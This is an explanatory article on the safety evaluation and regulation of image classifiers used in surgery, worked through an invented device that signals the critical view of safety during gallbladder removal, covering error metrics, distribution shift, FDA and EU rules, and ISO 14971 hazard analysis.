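# Safety requirements for image classifiers used in surgery and other medical settings

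## What image classifiers do in operating rooms and how their errors are counted

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of categories and gives each category a score. Hospitals mostly use classifiers on images that a doctor would otherwise read unaided. In radiology, Coreline Soft's AVIEW Aorta Metrics measures the aorta on chest CT scans, which requires first sorting pixels into aorta and everything else. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2026 (Ortho Spine News, *Coreline Soft Receives U.S. FDA 510(k) Clearance for AVIEW Aorta Metrics*, 2026). In pathology, Paige Prostate marks the area of a digitised biopsy slide most likely to contain cancer. In endoscopy, Medtronic's GI Genius marks possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy.

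In keyhole surgery, the surgeon watches video from a camera inside the body, so no extra sensor is needed to record the operation. A context-aware surgical system infers what is happening in the operation from this video or other signals, and adapts its display, warnings or actions to it. An image classifier usually makes this inference.

### Gallbladder removal and the green mark

Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, according to *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications* (Bar, Neimark and colleagues, 2020). The gallbladder drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to clip and cut the cystic duct. The complication surgeons fear most is bile duct injury, which typically happens when they clip or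 cut the common bile duct instead. It is rare, but it can endanger the patient's life and often leads to lawsuits.

*AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) recounts an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries. In 97% of them, the primary error was a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Failures of technical skill explained the other 3%.

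The critical view of safety is the exposure a surgeon should achieve before cutting, to rule out that illusion. It requires that the surgeon has cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle (the space between gallbladder, liver and ducts), that the lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver bed, and that only two structures enter the gallbladder. Guidelines recommend the view universally. Mascagni and colleagues report that video audits found it correctly achieved in 9% to 16% of operations.

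This illustration uses an invented device and invented figures. A manufacturer has built the device to help surgeons during gallbladder removal. A classifier scores the live video once a second, and a green mark appears on the surgeon's screen when the score indicates that the critical view has been reached. Otherwise the screen shows nothing extra.

The device can make two errors. It can withhold the mark when the view is there, which adds a few minutes of dissection or a second look. It can also show the mark when the view is not there. This second error, a false clearance, is the dangerous one because it may reassure a surgeon who is about to cut the wrong duct. A false clearance need not cause injury, since the surgeon still looks and most operations without a proper view end well. Hazard analysis traces how a false clearance could lead to an injury.

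### From a video frame to an output

A video frame is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the frame. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a map of where a simple pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Each later layer does the same to the maps from the layer before, so later layers can respond to larger things, such as the jaws of a grasper. The last layer produces one score per category. Training sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to bring the network's scores closer to labels that people have given the images.

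Twinanda, Shehata and colleagues (2016) built EndoNet, an early image classifier for gallbladder operations. It has five convolutional layers and two sets of seven outputs, one for the stages of the operation and one for the instruments in view. The team started from a network already trained on everyday photographs and tuned it on about 86,000 labelled surgical frames.

The raw outputs need converting into scores between 0 and 1. An operation is in only one stage at a time, so a softmax converts the stage outputs z₁ to z₇ into seven scores that add up to 1, with stage k scoring exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). Several instruments can be in view together, so each instrument is scored separately, as is each of the three conditions of the critical view. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) describes the real system most similar to the green-mark device. That system multiplies the three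 condition scores together, so three scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.73.

A threshold turns that number into an output. The mark appears at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8, even though the network is identical, so choosing the threshold is itself a safety decision. Xiang and colleagues applied several thresholds to the same scorer on 700 development videos. With the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common textbook choice, the system confirmed the view in 32% of the videos that lacked it. Their strictest rule cut this to 1.6%, but it also cut timely confirmations from 35% to 11% of the videos that had the view.

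Smoke or a passing instrument can spoil any single frame, so systems combine frames over time. EndoNet identified the correct stage of surgery in 75.2% of cases from single frames. Adding a statistical model of how stages follow one another raised this to 81.7% live and 92.0% when the model could use the whole recording. The 92.0% figure does not indicate live performance, because it relies on later frames. The same is true of results from the system of Bar and colleagues, in which one network scores short clips and a second reads the sequence of scores both forwards and backwards. Xiang and colleagues use a simpler method, taking the lowest score from the past three seconds so that a one-frame spike cannot confirm a detection.

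Newer designs such as transformers have overtaken CNNs in research contests, though CNNs remain common in medical devices. A transformer uses learned weights to relate every patch of an image, or every moment of a video, to the others. In the SAGES challenge, run by a society of American gastrointestinal surgeons, 13 teams competed to score the critical view on 1,000 videos from 24 countries. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams reached the top three in at least one of the challenge's three rankings. Three of them used transformers or mixtures of transformer and CNN. The fourth used a plain CNN and came second for how closely its probabilities matched the experts' opinions. For recognising stages, *SurgicalMamba* (2026) reports the best results so far on the usual benchmark with a state-space model, a design that carries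 forward a running summary of the video. The choice of design matters little to testers because they compare the images going in with the outputs coming out.

### What surgical systems recognise

*Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (Buchanan, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 113 studies in general surgery. Half dealt with anatomy and a third with the stage of the operation. About 15% dealt with instruments and about 15% with events such as bleeding, with some studies counted twice. Only 13 tested a system live in the operating room.

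Recognising the stage of an operation was the first of these tasks to have a standard benchmark. Twinanda and colleagues released that benchmark, Cholec80, along with EndoNet. Cholec80 contains 80 videos of gallbladder removal by 13 surgeons at one hospital in Strasbourg, with labels for seven stages and seven instruments. It is still the usual benchmark ten years later. *Shifted Window Temporal Transformer for YOLO-Guided Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Surgery* (2026) reports 92% accuracy on it, a typical current figure.

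Based on the average durations in Cholec80, clipping and cutting, the stage in which bile duct injuries happen, takes up about 7% of an operation, so a system could mislabel every second of it and still be 93% accurate. The system with 92% accuracy does well on the long dissection stages and less well on cleaning and coagulation, where its F1 score (a combined measure of how many of a stage's frames it finds and how many of its labels are right) is 0.73, compared with 0.95 on its best stage.

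Recognition accuracy also varies between instruments. EndoNet's average precision was above 95% for the hook, which is in view for much of the operation, and 59% for scissors, which appear briefly and look like graspers. Systems that mark anatomy, such as the ureter, nerves or the cystic duct, have a harder task because tissue has no crisp outline and varies between patients. Assessing the critical view also requires judging whether the surgeon has done enough, and experts differ on that.

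### How much an output can do

What a classifier's output is allowed to do matters as much as what it recognises. Four levels are worth keeping apart.

The lowest is a record made after surgery. Mascagni and colleagues describe EndoDigest, which cuts a recording down to a short video of the critical moments. Cedars-Sinai's *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery* describes a system that forecasts recovery from videos of prostate operations.

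The next use is showing information on a screen during the operation, and most of the products of 2025 and 2026 do this. Smith+Nephew's TESSA lays a 3D model of the patient's joint over live arthroscopy video. The FDA authorised it in July 2026 (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). Intuitive's Ion, a robotic system for lung biopsy, received clearance for AI software that compares live images with the earlier CT scan and corrects the navigation view. Intuitive planned a limited launch first and a broader US rollout in 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Surgeons have used Eureka, which highlights pelvic nerves on a separate monitor, in a series of 51 bowel operations.

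A warning goes further because it interrupts the surgeon. GoNoGoNet, a research system that colours safe and unsafe zones of dissection, comes close to this level when it flags that the surgeon is nearing a dangerous zone. At the highest level, a machine acts on the classifier's output. For example, a clip applier could stay locked until the classifier releases it. Mascagni and colleagues note that current surgical AI systems estimate information and do not make autonomous decisions.

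Regulators ask for evidence in proportion to risk, so the burden of proof rises along this scale as the chances to catch an error shrink. Someone can correct a wrong record the next day. A surgeon can check a wrong label on the screen against the anatomy if there is time, though people tend to accept the output of a machine that is usually right. A wrong warning diverts the surgeon's attention before anyone can check it. When a machine acts, an error may take effect immediately, leaving no time to correct it.

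The scale is only a first approximation, since a record used to decide whether a surgeon keeps a licence can do harm. The green mark bears on whether to take an irreversible step, and a surgeon may well read it as permission, even though it looks like mere information on a screen. It should therefore require at least as much evidence as a warning.

### Counting the errors

Four measures describe a yes-or-no output. For the green mark:

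- Sensitivity is the share of operations with the view reached in which the mark appears.
- Specificity is the share of operations without the view in which the mark stays off. The remainder are false clearances.
- Positive predictive value is the share of green marks that are right.
- Negative predictive value is the share of operations without a mark in which the view was indeed not reached.

Manufacturers like to quote sensitivity and specificity. A surgeon looking at a green mark needs the positive predictive value, and that depends on how often the view is reached in the first place. Take a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1,000 judged operations:

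| | View reached in half | In a fifth | In a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations with the view | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Correct green marks (90% of these) | 450 | 180 | 90 |
| Operations without the view | 500 | 800 | 900 |
| False clearances (5% of these) | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| Share of green marks that are wrong | 5.3% | 18.2% | 33.3% |

All three columns describe the same device. In the last column, which matches the video audits most closely, one green mark in three is wrong. Plain accuracy does not reveal this problem. If surgeons reach the view in a tenth of operations, even a device that never shows a mark is 90% accurate.

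Real systems do worse than the invented one. The view was present in 21% of the 300 test videos in the SAGES challenge. With a standard threshold, the main system of Xiang and colleagues confirmed it in 54 videos, and 25 of those confirmations were wrong. Its specificity was just under 90% and its sensitivity was 47%.

Error rates also depend on the unit counted. The table counts operations, but many studies count frames. If a device wrongly showed green on 5% of frames, with errors independent from one second to the next, it would give at least one false clearance during the 90 seconds before clipping in 99% of operations without the view. Requiring three green seconds in a row would reduce that to about 1%. Neither figure holds in practice, because neighbouring frames look alike and a misleading view tends to persist. Per-frame specificity is therefore a poor guide to the risk per operation,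 and testers have to measure that risk directly, on enough operations to estimate it precisely.

The error count also depends on who decides whether the view was reached. In the SAGES data, three experts vote on each video. In 27% of the training videos where the majority judged the view lacking, one expert thought it sufficient. Xiang and colleagues set their threshold so that false confirmations should average 10%, and the rate on the test videos was 10.5%. But it was 8 in 39 (21%) for the disputed videos and 17 in 199 (9%) for the rest. The disputed group is small, and its true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 37%. Still, a higher rate makes sense for disputed videos, because they look most like the ones that pass, and a classifier that tracks expert opinion well will score them high.

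All these figures describe performance on the test data. They may not hold under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Towards Robust Algorithms for Surgical Phase Recognition via Digital Twin Representation*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer that named the right stage 92.2% of the time on Cholec80. Its accuracy fell to 76.4% on Cholec80 videos with altered hue, brightness and contrast, and to 56.0% and 8.9% on two sets of practice operations on pig tissue. Pig organs on a bench are an extreme change, and no hospital should expect a drop to 8.9%. The altered colours are closer to what a different camera might produce, and a new hospital can also have different surgeons and patients.

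A shift can change how common each class is without changing how the images look. Surgeons had reached the view in 29% of the SAGES training videos but only 21% of the test videos. That difference would raise the share of the green-mark device's green marks that are wrong from 12% to 17%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

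## Which laws and standards apply to a surgical image classifier

A tester should begin with the device's intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, which patients it is for, where it is used and who uses it. The intended use determines whether a classifier counts as a medical device and largely determines its risk class. How much evidence regulators will want depends on that class.

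### Intended use

Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has a similar definition that also includes prediction and prognosis. Regulators in both places consider advertising as well as labels when they determine intended use, so a manufacturer cannot avoid device regulation by calling the green mark educational in the manual if its brochure promises fewer bile duct injuries.

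Suppose the manufacturer sells the same network, with the same weights, in three versions. The first selects teaching excerpts from old recordings for a surgical college. It has no medical purpose and is probably not a medical device. The second is a medical device because it shows the green mark to a hospital's surgeons during the operation. The third also controls an instrument, keeping the clip applier locked until the score passes the threshold. An error in this version can stop the surgeon from clipping or unlock the applier at the wrong moment, so regulators would ask for the most evidence for it.

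For the green mark, the statement might describe software that assists trained surgeons during keyhole gallbladder removal in adults by indicating when the video shows the critical view of safety. This wording affects what the manufacturer has to test. Because the statement specifies adults, the manufacturer doesn't need to study the device in children, and a hospital that uses it on children does so without evidence. Because the statement doesn't exclude acutely inflamed gallbladders, the manufacturer has to test the device in those operations too, where the anatomy is often hardest to read.

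### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Many class I devices need no review before sale. All other devices have three main routes to market.

In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the predicate need not contain any AI. The manufacturer of AVIEW Aorta Metrics, the software that measures the aorta on CT scans, used a 510(k).

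The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and writes special controls, which are requirements that every later device of that type must also meet. GI Genius and Paige Prostate both entered the US market this way in 2021. The special controls for GI Genius's type are a good guide to the requirements a surgical classifier might face. Manufacturers have to test the algorithm on its own, measure how much the device delays and degrades the endoscope's picture, run a clinical performance study and show that users can work with the device safely. The regulation sets no numerical requirements for any of these tests.

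Class III devices go through premarket approval. The manufacturer cannot rely on a predicate device and must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness with its own evidence, which usually includes clinical trials.

GI Genius could not serve as a predicate for the green mark, because finding polyps in the colon is a different intended use. Unless the FDA has already cleared a device that judges the critical view, the manufacturer would probably request De Novo classification. The FDA could refuse if it thought no set of special controls could make the risk of a false green mark acceptable, and the manufacturer would then need premarket approval. The version that locks the clip applier would be more likely to end up in class III.

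### Why software that reads images gets no exemption

Manufacturers sometimes hope to avoid all of this by calling their product decision support. Congress did exclude some decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version only three weeks old, explains the four criteria that such software must meet, all of them at once:

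1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that acquires signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

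The green mark fails the first criterion because a frame from a surgical camera is a medical image. The FDA defines a medical image as any image that was acquired for a medical purpose or that software analyses for one. The criterion concerns only the input, so it doesn't matter how simple the software is or how modest its advice. In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a radiologist's written report of low bone density and small fractures, along with the patient's age and sex, and lists options for follow-up. That software is not a device, but it would be if it found the low bone density on the scan itself.

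Even without the first criterion, the green mark would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption. The FDA's examples of exempt software assume that the decision is not time-critical and that the user has time to review the basis for the advice. A surgeon holding a clip applier has only seconds to decide, and the mark comes with no explanation. The 2026 guidance contains a concession for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but the software must still meet all the other criteria.

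The 2026 revision of the FDA's clinical decision support guidance changed very little for image analysis, although it attracted attention as a loosening of the rules. In *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Medmarc, which insures device companies, describes the image criterion as largely the same in the 2022 and 2026 versions. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), also found no fundamental deregulatory shift.

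### The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, which discusses non-AI predicates, is the closest thing to an official list of what the agency wants to see. It is not binding, because FDA guidance only describes the agency's current thinking and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. It is also still a draft, marked as not for implementation. It is worth following anyway, because the FDA based it on its experience of reviewing AI devices, and reviewers are likely to ask for the same things whether or not it is final.

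The draft covers the whole life of a device, and its recommendations apply to 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval submissions. The table below lists the draft's main parts on the left and applies them to the invented device on the right.

| Part of the submission | What the green-mark manufacturer might supply |
|---|---|
| Device description | Compatible cameras, the output, and the point in the operation where surgeons use it |
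| User interface and labelling | How the mark looks, what its absence means, and known weaknesses |
| Risk assessment | How a false clearance could lead to injury, and what makes that less likely |
| Data management | Where the videos came from, who labelled them, and how the team kept test patients out of training |
| Model description and development | The network's design, its training, and the reason for the threshold |
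| Validation | Results on new operations, including results for subgroups of patients, and evidence that surgeons use the mark correctly |
| Performance monitoring | A plan for noticing a decline after release |
| Cybersecurity | Protection of the video feed and the model against tampering |
| Public summary | A short account of the device and its results, for example as a model card (a standard summary of a model) |

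A submission that covers every row can still be inadequate, because the FDA warns that the draft does not describe everything a submission may need. For much of the rest, the agency refers manufacturers to its general guidance on device software. The draft also does not specify how well the device must perform. The FDA writes that it will take a risk-based approach to deciding on specific tests, and it encourages manufacturers to discuss new validation methods early through its Q-Submission programme. In practice, manufacturers can use those discussions to find out whether the agency will accept a proposed pass mark.

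The FDA does not appear to have finalised its draft guidance on AI by early December 2026. According to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, the agency had received 48 comments when the comment period closed in April 2025. Some asked whether the guidance should cover only advanced types of AI. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list, which MedTech Dive described as work the agency would do if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it moved to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which runs until the end of September 2027. This does not guarantee publication by then, since the fiscal 2027 list includes a document held over from the year before.

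The FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. The paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, as the law firm Katten notes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. A classifier that only scores fixed categories does not generate content.

### Surgical robots

The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* treats robotic devices as one type within a wider family that also includes planning and navigation systems. A classifier on an ordinary camera tower is not a robot, but manufacturers increasingly build image analysis into robots, and the FDA now has a separate draft for those.

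In September 2026, the FDA released a 50-page draft guidance on premarket submissions for robotically assisted surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists its topics, which include system stability and latency, control of instrument motion, visualisation, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. Latency and visualisation would matter immediately if the classifier's green mark appeared on a robot's console, because the overlay could delay the picture, and therefore the surgeon's response, or hide tissue from view.

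The FDA's draft guidance on robotic surgical systems applies to those under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) describes the draft as apparently the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, more than 30 years after surgeons first used a robot in the United States. The draft excludes autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, which means that the surgeon's console is outside the operating room where the patient lies. The FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to these systems too.

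This exclusion matters for classifiers because it applies where their errors are most dangerous. A robot that showed the green mark to a surgeon, who then decided whether to clip, would probably fit the draft, but a robot that placed the clip by itself once the score passed the threshold would not. A lock that the classifier releases falls between these cases, so a manufacturer planning one should ask the FDA before designing the trial.

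Most of the reaction to the draft has concerned other issues. *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements and closer alignment with other FDA guidance. They also raised questions about animal testing and simulation. A surgical classifier could need both kinds of test, because no ethics committee would let researchers injure patients' bile ducts to test the software.

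The FDA took up the excluded systems at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. The announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), said the FDA wanted to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients how to weigh the benefits and risks of such devices. The agenda included terminology, technical considerations and future policy. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. A workshop creates no requirements, so for now manufacturers of autonomous systems have only general device law and what the FDA tells them in meetings to work from. The draft for ordinary robots is also on the list for completion in fiscal 2027.

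### Risk classes in the European Union

In the EU, the rules of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) determine whether software is a medical device and which risk class it belongs to. The four main classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. For most class I software, manufacturers declare conformity themselves. From class IIa upwards, they need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

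Rule 11 of the MDR's Annex VIII sets the class of most software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

Read literally, Rule 11 could put the green mark in class III, because a bile duct injury can kill. European guidance on software is less strict because it also takes into account how much the information contributes to the decision. Information that drives the management of a critical situation belongs in class IIb, and information that directly determines a diagnosis or treatment belongs in class III. The manufacturer would argue for IIb, since the surgeon still looks and decides. A notified body could reply that a green mark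 shown just before an irreversible cut does more than contribute to the decision. Either class is expensive, and class III brings closer scrutiny of the technical file and usually a clinical investigation.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11. A Commission official told RAPS that the aim is to match the class better to clinical risk and avoid putting software in a high class when it has little effect on patients. The industry supports the aim but doubts the wording. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, warns in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) of systematic over-classification under the rule's current design. COCIR, the imaging industry's association, objects that the key terms in the Commission's text, "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing", remain too open to interpretation, and offers alternative wording in *Targeted revision of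 EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*. The green mark illustrates the difficulty, because its class depends on whether it informs or drives. Until Parliament and the member states adopt a change, manufacturers have to work with the existing rule.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI software. Under Article 6(1), software is high-risk if it is a product covered by listed EU product laws, including the MDR, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product needs third-party assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, considers it settled that devices meeting these conditions are high-risk. AI software in MDR class IIa or above is therefore generally high-risk under the AI Act, while software that manufacturers can certify themselves generally is not. A softer Rule 11 would exempt some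 products from both third-party assessment under the MDR and the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The AI Act's application to medical devices was disputed until May 2026. The Commission had proposed moving the MDR to Section B of the Act's annex. The Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to products listed there, and lawmakers are supposed to work them into the sector's own rules over time. Bitkom supported the move as a way to avoid duplicate regulation. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) opposed it because it wanted the duties on accuracy and robustness to keep applying to devices, and it argued that the Act already offered ways to simplify compliance. On 7 May 2026, Parliament and Council agreed to leave the MDR where it was, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports. MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption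 after pressure from Germany while medical devices had not.

Article 15, the most important provision for a tester, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, which for the green mark would include smoke and a dirty lens. It must also withstand attempts to manipulate it, for example with images altered to cause errors. Article 9 adds that manufacturers must test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the intended purpose, but neither article gives numerical values.

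These duties do not apply to devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and changed several things that affect a surgical classifier:

- The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The late arrival of technical standards was one of the main reasons.
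- A device type already lawfully on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly.
- The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where manufacturers may skip particular AI Act duties because the sector's own law protects people equally well. Article 15 is among the provisions it can limit.
- By 1 August 2027 the Commission must also publish guidelines on fitting AI risks into existing risk and quality management.

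The second of these changes may lead some manufacturers to put off updates that would make a device safer. A manufacturer that launches the green mark in early 2028 can keep selling it unchanged, but the full set of duties applies if it later retrains the network to cope with a new camera and the retraining counts as a significant change in design.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers them. Functions that only assist the user or add convenience are not safety functions. Describing the green mark as user assistance would not help a manufacturer much. If the software is sold on its own, it is itself the product and the definition is irrelevant. If it is part of a camera tower, its purpose is to prevent bile duct injuries, and a false clearance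 endangers the patient.

MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board, explains how the MDR and the AI Act fit together. Manufacturers can keep one quality system, one technical file and a single conformity assessment, adding the evidence that the AI Act requires. High-risk status under the AI Act does not by itself raise a device's class under the MDR. The guidance dates from June 2025, so its timetable is no longer reliable.

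Manufacturers may face delays in getting a certificate. The Omnibus allows notified bodies for medical devices to assess AI Act compliance without a separate AI designation for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if they meet certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. A manufacturer choosing a notified body now should ask whether it has applied for the AI designation.

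### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device rules are based on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which followed older EU directives. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces these rules, which put much software in a lower risk class than the MDR does. Great Britain also accepts many devices with EU certification, so a manufacturer that has satisfied a notified body has most of the evidence it needs. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The UK government judged in its *Explanatory Memorandum* that the Commission's proposed changes to the MDR would broadly bring EU law closer to policy in Great Britain.

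### What the standards demand

Laws set aims, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. The standards are usually voluntary, but following them makes a review easier. In the United States, a manufacturer can declare conformity to a standard that the FDA recognises. In the EU, a device that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The FDA has gone further with ISO 13485, which has been part of its quality system regulation since February 2026.

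| Standard | What it demands | Numerical robustness limit for a classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | A process for finding hazards, estimating and controlling risks, and following them after release | No. The manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable risk |
| AAMI 34971 | Guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, including risks from biased data and from users' overtrust | No |
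| IEC 62304 | Planned and documented software development, stricter when a failure could cause worse harm | No |
| IEC 62366-1 | Analysis of how users could make mistakes, and tests with representative users | No |
| IEC 60601-1 | Electrical, mechanical and thermal safety of medical equipment, and preservation of its essential performance | No, though it has many limits for hardware |
| ISO 13485 | A quality management system covering design, suppliers, records and complaints | No |
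| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, including formal proofs that an output stays stable over a stated range of inputs | No. The user chooses the property and the range |
| BS 30440 | Auditable criteria for healthcare AI, from the first idea through validation to use and monitoring | No |
| IEC 63450 (in preparation) | Methods for testing medical devices that use AI | Its subject is how to test, not what score to reach |

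The standards in the table differ greatly in how directly they address the network. A company can satisfy ISO 13485 and IEC 62304 even if its classifier fails whenever there is smoke. The records kept under those standards make it possible to find out who chose the training data and what changed between versions, which matters a great deal after an accident, but certification is not evidence of robustness. The 24029 series addresses robustness directly, though it was not written for medicine. It can help a team specify and check that the green mark should not switch on when brightness changes by up to 10%, for example, but not determine whether 10% covers the lamps used at a particular hospital.

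In normal use, IEC 60601-1 limits the leakage current through a patient's body to 100 microamps for most equipment in contact with the patient, and to 10 microamps for equipment that may touch the heart. Every manufacturer measures the same quantity in the same way, and a hospital engineer can repeat the test. The hardware that runs the green-mark software would have to meet these limits, but the classifier itself has no comparable fixed limit to meet.

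### Who sets the pass mark

For robustness, the rules mostly prescribe a process and leave the pass mark to the manufacturer. None of the laws and standards above sets a limit on how much sensitivity a surgical classifier may lose in smoke, or how often it may give a false clearance. The AI Act comes closest because it requires thresholds to be set before testing, but it lets the manufacturer choose them.

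An FDA reviewer can still reject a study whose performance target was too low, and a notified body can withhold its certificate. The 510(k) route also creates an informal minimum, because each new device has to be as safe and effective as its predicate. How firm that minimum is depends on how difficult the test cases were. If the predicate reached 95% specificity on difficult operations and the new device reached 95% on easy ones, the devices are not equivalent even though their figures match.

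Regulators can set numerical performance requirements for medical devices. For glucose sensors that work with insulin pumps, the FDA's special controls require that the share of readings within 20% of the laboratory value have a lower 95% confidence bound above 87%. The EU's common specifications require HIV antibody screening tests to reach a specificity of at least 99.5% in blood donors. For surgical software, the FDA could likewise write a maximum rate of false clearances into the special controls for a new device type, and the European Commission can adopt common specifications under both the MDR and the AI Act.

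There is a good case for holding all manufacturers to a common limit. A manufacturer that sets its own pass mark has a commercial interest in choosing one its product will reach. Hospitals rarely have the staff to judge whether a threshold was reasonable, and two reviewers may judge it differently. Without a common limit, a company that spends two more years improving its classifier can end up competing with one that wrote a more lenient protocol. Leniency can make a large difference, since in Xiang and colleagues' tests the choice of threshold alone changed the rate of false confirmations twentyfold.

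The objections to performance limits are mostly about measurement. Laboratories can check a glucose reading against a reference method, but the reference label for a critical view comes from a vote among surgeons, who often disagree. A limit on false clearances would mean little unless the regulator also specified who labels the videos and how many borderline cases the test must include. Robustness is even harder to measure because smoke has no agreed unit. Laboratories may disagree on whether the same smoke is "moderate" or "severe", and a manufacturer could meet a limit by simulating smoke that its network happens to handle well.

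A single limit on false clearances can also favour the wrong device, because a classifier that never shows a green mark has no false clearances. Xiang and colleagues' strictest rule went some way towards this, as it rarely confirmed the view in time even when the view was there. A regulator would need to set a minimum for usefulness as well as a maximum for error, and the right balance depends on what surgeons do when the mark stays off. A fixed limit can also hold back improvement if manufacturers aim only to meet a figure that was ambitious when the regulator set it.

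These objections are strong against a general robustness limit for medical AI. A figure that suited a polyp detector, where a false alarm wastes a few seconds, would be far too loose for the green mark. The objections are weaker against a limit for one narrow device type that specifies its test in the same document. Devices that judge the critical view would be a reasonable place to start, because the dangerous error is easy to name, the definition of the view is widely accepted, and experts have already labelled videos for it on a large scale in the SAGES challenge. The field still lacks a set of videos that no manufacturer has seen, and an organisation willing to keep it secret and run the tests.

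## Finding how a wrong classification could harm a patient

A manufacturer that sets its own pass mark has to justify it with a hazard analysis. To justify a 5% limit on false clearances, for example, the manufacturer has to work out how a false clearance leads to an injury, how often that happens, and what might prevent the injury.

### The ISO 14971 procedure

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. General AI standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a difference that ISO (2026) notes in the final draft of its guide to machine learning in medical devices. The general definition suits business planning, but a risk register based on it could rank a late product launch above a bile duct injury, so it can't replace a register based on the ISO 14971 definition.

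The team starts from the intended use and adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a trainee treating the green mark as an instruction to clip. It then has to distinguish the hazard, the hazardous situation and the harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case a false clearance. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, such as when the surgeon has the clip applier around the common bile duct and the mark is green. The harm is the injury. The team also records the sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the harm, because most false clearances do not lead to injury.

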